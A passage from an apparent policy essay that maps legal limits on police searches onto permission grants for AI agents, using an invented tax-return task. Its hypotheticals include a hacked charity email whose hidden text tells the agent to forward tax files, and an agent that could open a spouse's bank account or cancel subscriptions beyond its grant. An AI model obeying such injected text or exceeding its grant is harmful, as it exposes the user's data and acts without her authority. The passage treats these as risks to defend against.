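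The police followed another Dutch rule, but it did not achieve its aim. The government wanted to avoid encouraging the trade in unknown security flaws, so it required the police to buy a new software licence for every case. The inspectorate found that this raised police costs and might have put more money into the market the rule was meant to restrain. The government has since dropped the rule.

A limit on agents could backfire in a similar way. If a company makes its agent ask before opening each file, staff may give it permanent access to the whole folder to stop the questions. A compliance report would then show no violations, because every file the agent opened would be authorised. The company would notice the problem only if it also counted the files the agent opened that the task didn't need.

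## The limits applied to one agent task

Someone has to write down what an agent's task allows before anyone can count the files it opened unnecessarily. The example below shows how that might look for one task. Ruth, her accounts and the numbers describing them are invented.

On 1 March 2026, Ruth asks an agent on her laptop to gather the documents for her 2025 tax return and save copies in a new folder. She has 40,000 messages in Gmail and 6,000 files in Google Drive. Her bank account has 104 documents, made up of 12 monthly statements and one tax form for each of the past eight years. For the return, she needs 35 emails, 12 files and 13 bank documents, or 60 documents in all. She doesn't know in advance exactly which emails and files she needs.

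### The grant

The program that runs the agent drafts a grant from Ruth's request, and she approves it before the agent opens anything. The brackets give the legal source of each limit.

| Limit | Ruth's grant | What can enforce it today |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (particularity) | Mail from 12 named senders; 40 files Ruth selects; statements and tax forms from one bank account | Account providers for the files and the bank; a separate filter for the mail |
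| Permitted actions (German limits on changing a device) | Read, and save copies in one new folder; no sending, sharing, deleting or paying | Account providers for the mail and the bank; the agent program for the files |
| Expiry (American wiretap orders) | When the folder is complete or after 24 hours, whichever comes first | Account provider for the bank; the agent program for the rest |
| Look-back period (German source interception) | 1 January 2025 to 1 March 2026 | Account provider for the bank; a filter for the mail; Ruth's own selection for the files |
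| Purpose (German rules on reusing data) | Ruth's 2025 tax return; no advertising, training or profile | The model's judgement during the task; the company's promise afterwards |
| Minimisation (core area of private life) | Close irrelevant or intimate material and keep no notes on it | Mostly the model's judgement |
| Approval (judicial warrants) | Ruth approves the grant and anything that widens it | The agent program and the providers' consent screens |
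| Log (German logging duty) | A reference for every item opened, copied or refused | The agent program, with some help from the operating system |
| Consequence of overreach (exclusion) | Discard results based on out-of-scope items and tell Ruth | The agent program, if it tracks what each result depends on |

The look-back period runs two months past the end of the tax year because banks and employers often send their annual forms in January and February. A limit of "2025 only" would miss many of the documents Ruth needs most.

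### What providers can and can't enforce

Banks come closest to enforcing a grant like this. SecureAuth's *FDX Consent APIs* gives an example, in a US data-sharing format, of a request for one-time access to named categories of data, with a look-back period of 60 days. Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, lists tax documents, statements and transactions as separate categories. Ruth could therefore leave out transactions, but this protects her less than it seems to because her monthly statements also list them. In Britain, Open Banking UK's *Account and Transaction API Profile* lets a consent include start and end dates for the data and a date when access ends.

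Banks don't have to support a format just because it exists, and the American rules are unsettled. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* that the Trump administration was reviewing an unreleased proposal on consumers' rights to their financial data.

Google Drive can limit a program to the files a user picks. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to ask for broad access if their app handles only specific files. But the per-file permission lets a program modify those files as well as read them, so the agent program has to block changes itself.

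The limits are weakest in Gmail. Add-ons that work inside Gmail have some narrower options, but Google otherwise lets outside programs either read every message or see only details such as headers and labels. It has no permission for particular senders or dates. Google's *Method*, a reference page for developers, explains that a program with headers-only access can't use Gmail's search, so a program needs permission to read every message just to search for the 12 senders. With headers alone, it would have to go through the whole mailbox, and listing 40,000 messages at 500 per request would take 80 requests.

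*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this problem to OAuth, the standard online services use to issue access tokens. An OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as reading mail, rather than the particular operations a task needs. The paper proposes an alternative that authorises only the service calls the user's task requires.

Ruth doesn't need to wait for Google to adopt a new standard. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) studied 62 apps that use Google accounts and judged that 50 asked for more data than they needed. One of them, Wellybox, needs only receipts. Their solution is a program on the user's device that fetches the data, filters it and passes on only what the user has agreed to share. A similar filter could hold Ruth's mail token and give the agent only messages from the 12 senders within the look-back period. This works only if the agent can't also open a browser where Ruth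 is logged in to Gmail.

The agent program should also revoke its own tokens when the 24 hours are up. According to Li and colleagues, most providers end an app's access only after it has gone unused for six months, so an agent that Ruth uses every month would otherwise never lose it.

Folder permissions are a further complication on Ruth's laptop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of Windows that gives each agent its own account. Separate accounts help with the log because they separate the agent's actions from the user's, as Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains. But the preview treated six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, as a single block with read and write access, so an agent that only needed to save tax forms in Documents could also change the family photos. Apple's newer controls, which can limit an app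 to particular folders, suit Ruth's grant better.

### How much the grant reduces exposure

The table multiplies the items within the agent's reach by the days of access, and leaves out anything that arrives later.

| Arrangement | Messages | Files | Bank documents | Total items | Days | Item-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent whole-account access, over one year | 40,000 | 6,000 | 104 | 46,104 | 365 | 16,827,960 |
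| Grant without a mail filter | 40,000 | 40 | 13 | 40,053 | 1 | 40,053 |
| Grant with a mail filter | 180 | 40 | 13 | 233 | 1 | 233 |

Without the filter, the grant cuts exposure by a factor of about 420 (16,827,960 ÷ 40,053). Nearly all of that reduction comes from the expiry date, because the agent can still reach 87% of the items. The filter cuts exposure by a further factor of about 172, which brings the total reduction to a factor of roughly 72,000.

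Even the full grant covers almost four times the 60 items Ruth needs, but that is still much tighter than usual. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. If Ruth's agent had permanent access, it would need about 0.13% of what it could reach.

The filter can still read all 40,000 messages, so a flaw in it could expose them. The measure also counts a shop receipt and a bank statement as equally sensitive, and it leaves out what the agent creates. Ruth's finished folder has her tax number, salary and bank details in one place, which makes it more useful to an identity thief than most of her mailbox. The agent should lose access to the folder when the grant ends, and Ruth should keep it somewhere her other agents can't read.

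### A search result opens a medical letter

Ruth's health insurer is one of the 12 senders because it issues a tax form for her premiums. The agent opens one of the insurer's emails, titled "Your 2025 statement", and finds a letter about her treatment for depression.

The agent should close the letter, keep no notes on it and continue the task. The agent program should also remove the text from the model's running context. The log needs only the message's reference number.

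The letter was within the grant's scope and look-back period, so minimisation is the deciding limit here. Opening the letter was reasonable given the sender and subject line, much as officers may listen to the start of an ambiguous call, but copying it into the tax folder would not be. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, treats an action as over-privileged if it goes beyond the authority in the user's request or isn't necessary for the task, so under its definition an agent can overreach with a document it was allowed to open.

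Applying police law here clearly means stopping, deleting the material and not using it. But the model still has to identify the letter as irrelevant or intimate. The rule also needs an exception that a suspect wouldn't get, because the letter is Ruth's own and the cost of the treatment might reduce her tax. The agent can ask her at the end whether she wants to include medical expenses.

### A statement in a spouse's account

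Ruth files a joint tax return with her husband, Tom, who has a savings account in his own name at the same bank. The return needs his interest statement. Tom is still logged in to the bank's website on the laptop they share, so the agent could open the statement in seconds.

The agent should stay out of Tom's account because it is outside the scope of the grant, which covers only one other account. The agent should gather everything else and report that one statement is missing. Tom can then send the statement to Ruth or approve a grant for that single document.

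Browser limits may not protect Tom's account. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that restricts Chrome's agent to websites relevant to the task. Ruth's and Tom's accounts are on the same website, so a limit based on the site can't allow access to one and block the other. Chrome also asks the user before its agent visits a banking site, but Ruth is the user here and may well say yes.

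The law gives a partial answer. Police with a warrant for one person's account would need fresh authorisation to search another's. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a person can consent to a search of property if they share authority over it with someone else. By analogy, Ruth could let the agent into a joint account, but sharing a laptop with Tom gives her no authority over his savings.

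The law is less helpful on who should give the new permission. Police can ask a judge to overrule Tom's objection, and solving a serious crime may justify that, but finishing a tax return doesn't, particularly when Ruth can easily ask him herself. This is one of the few cases where requiring a third party's consent is practical, because there is only one person to ask.

### "And cancel anything I don't use"

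While the agent is working, Ruth notices a forgotten subscription on a statement and adds, "and cancel anything I don't use." The statements show nine regular payments, including a gym, two streaming services and home insurance.

The agent can see what Ruth pays for but not what she uses. It could look for clues in her email and browsing history, but that would require much more access than the tax return does. It could also get the answer badly wrong, since people pay for home insurance and hope never to use it. Some cancellations are hard to reverse, for example if the old price is no longer available.

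The limit on permitted actions stops the agent from cancelling the gym membership, because the grant doesn't allow it to cancel anything. *SkillScope* defines over-privilege relative to the task, so cancelling the membership would be over-privileged under Ruth's first request and might be legitimate under her second. The agent should finish the tax folder, show her the nine payments and ask which ones to cancel. If she chooses three, each cancellation needs a new grant that covers one service and one action.

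Police law offers almost nothing on the main question, because officers executing a warrant are collecting evidence and never have to guess which of a suspect's contracts the suspect would like to end. Its rules on purpose do support using the bank statements to make the list, because Ruth has asked for it. The old objection to general warrants also explains why "anything" is too vague. But an assistant that refused every vague request, as a judge can refuse a vague warrant application, would be useless.

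### An email asks for the files

One of the 12 senders is a charity, and someone has hacked its email account. Its latest donation receipt contains hidden text telling the agent to forward all the tax documents to a "verification office". The mail filter lets the message through because it comes from the charity's address.

The agent should ignore the instruction, set the receipt aside for Ruth to check and carry on with the other documents. In its final report, the agent program should show Ruth the instruction and where it came from.

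The limit on permitted actions also covers this case, but here an account provider can enforce it. Gmail's permission to read messages doesn't include sending them, so the agent can't forward the files from Ruth's mailbox even if the model is fooled by the text.

An attacker may also try to get the agent to share a file. A program that can modify a file on the drive may be able to share it too, which is another reason for the agent program to block changes. An agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains it. Parker explains that Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Chrome also has a second model check each proposed action against the user's goal. This model sees a description of the action but none of the untrusted web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.

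Under the law, a message that officers find during a search can't extend their warrant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reaches a similar conclusion by treating prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the agent follows a stranger's text using the user's authority. The legal principle doesn't provide a way to stop a model from obeying that text, so it matters more that the agent has no permission to send.

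The attack becomes harder to stop if Ruth later asks the agent to email the folder to her accountant. The agent then needs permission to send, and hidden text could give it a false address for the accountant. The agent program should allow only recipients Ruth has already approved. When Noyan added a fixed list like this for external email to the task-scoped permission system, the system granted permissions more accurately, and the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%.

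### Counting the interruptions

Ruth has to make these decisions, assuming that the agent cancels the three services through a browser with Chrome's checks:

| What Ruth has to do | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Approve the grant | 1 |
| Allow access to her Google account | 1 |
| Select 40 files | 1 |
| Approve access at the bank | 1 |
| Review the folder, the missing statement, the question about medical costs and the blocked instruction | 1 |
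| Choose which payments to cancel | 1 |
| Approve the sign-in and the cancellation at three services | 6 |
| Total | 12 |

The tax documents account for five of the 12. Three of the hard moments cause no extra interruptions, because the agent can safely leave them until its final report. If it asked before opening each item, Ruth could face as many as 233 requests. Selecting the files will take her the most time, though it counts as only one interruption.

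With permanent access, Ruth would approve the Google and bank connections once and get no access requests in later years. The grant interrupts her five times whenever she does the job, which seems reasonable for sensitive work that she does once a year.

The count holds only if the grant is right the first time. A system that erred as often as Noyan's classifier would fail or have to ask at least one more question in about one task in five. Ruth might also approve requests too easily. In a test with 100 people, Li and colleagues found that users were 56–78% less likely to refuse narrow requests than conventional broad ones. That is encouraging if people noticed the requests were narrower, but it doesn't show that they checked whether the task needed the data.

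The same procedure would be too burdensome for everyday errands. For those, Ruth would do better to set a few standing limits once, such as a filter that always hides mail from her bank and doctors, and use a full grant only when a task needs access beyond them.
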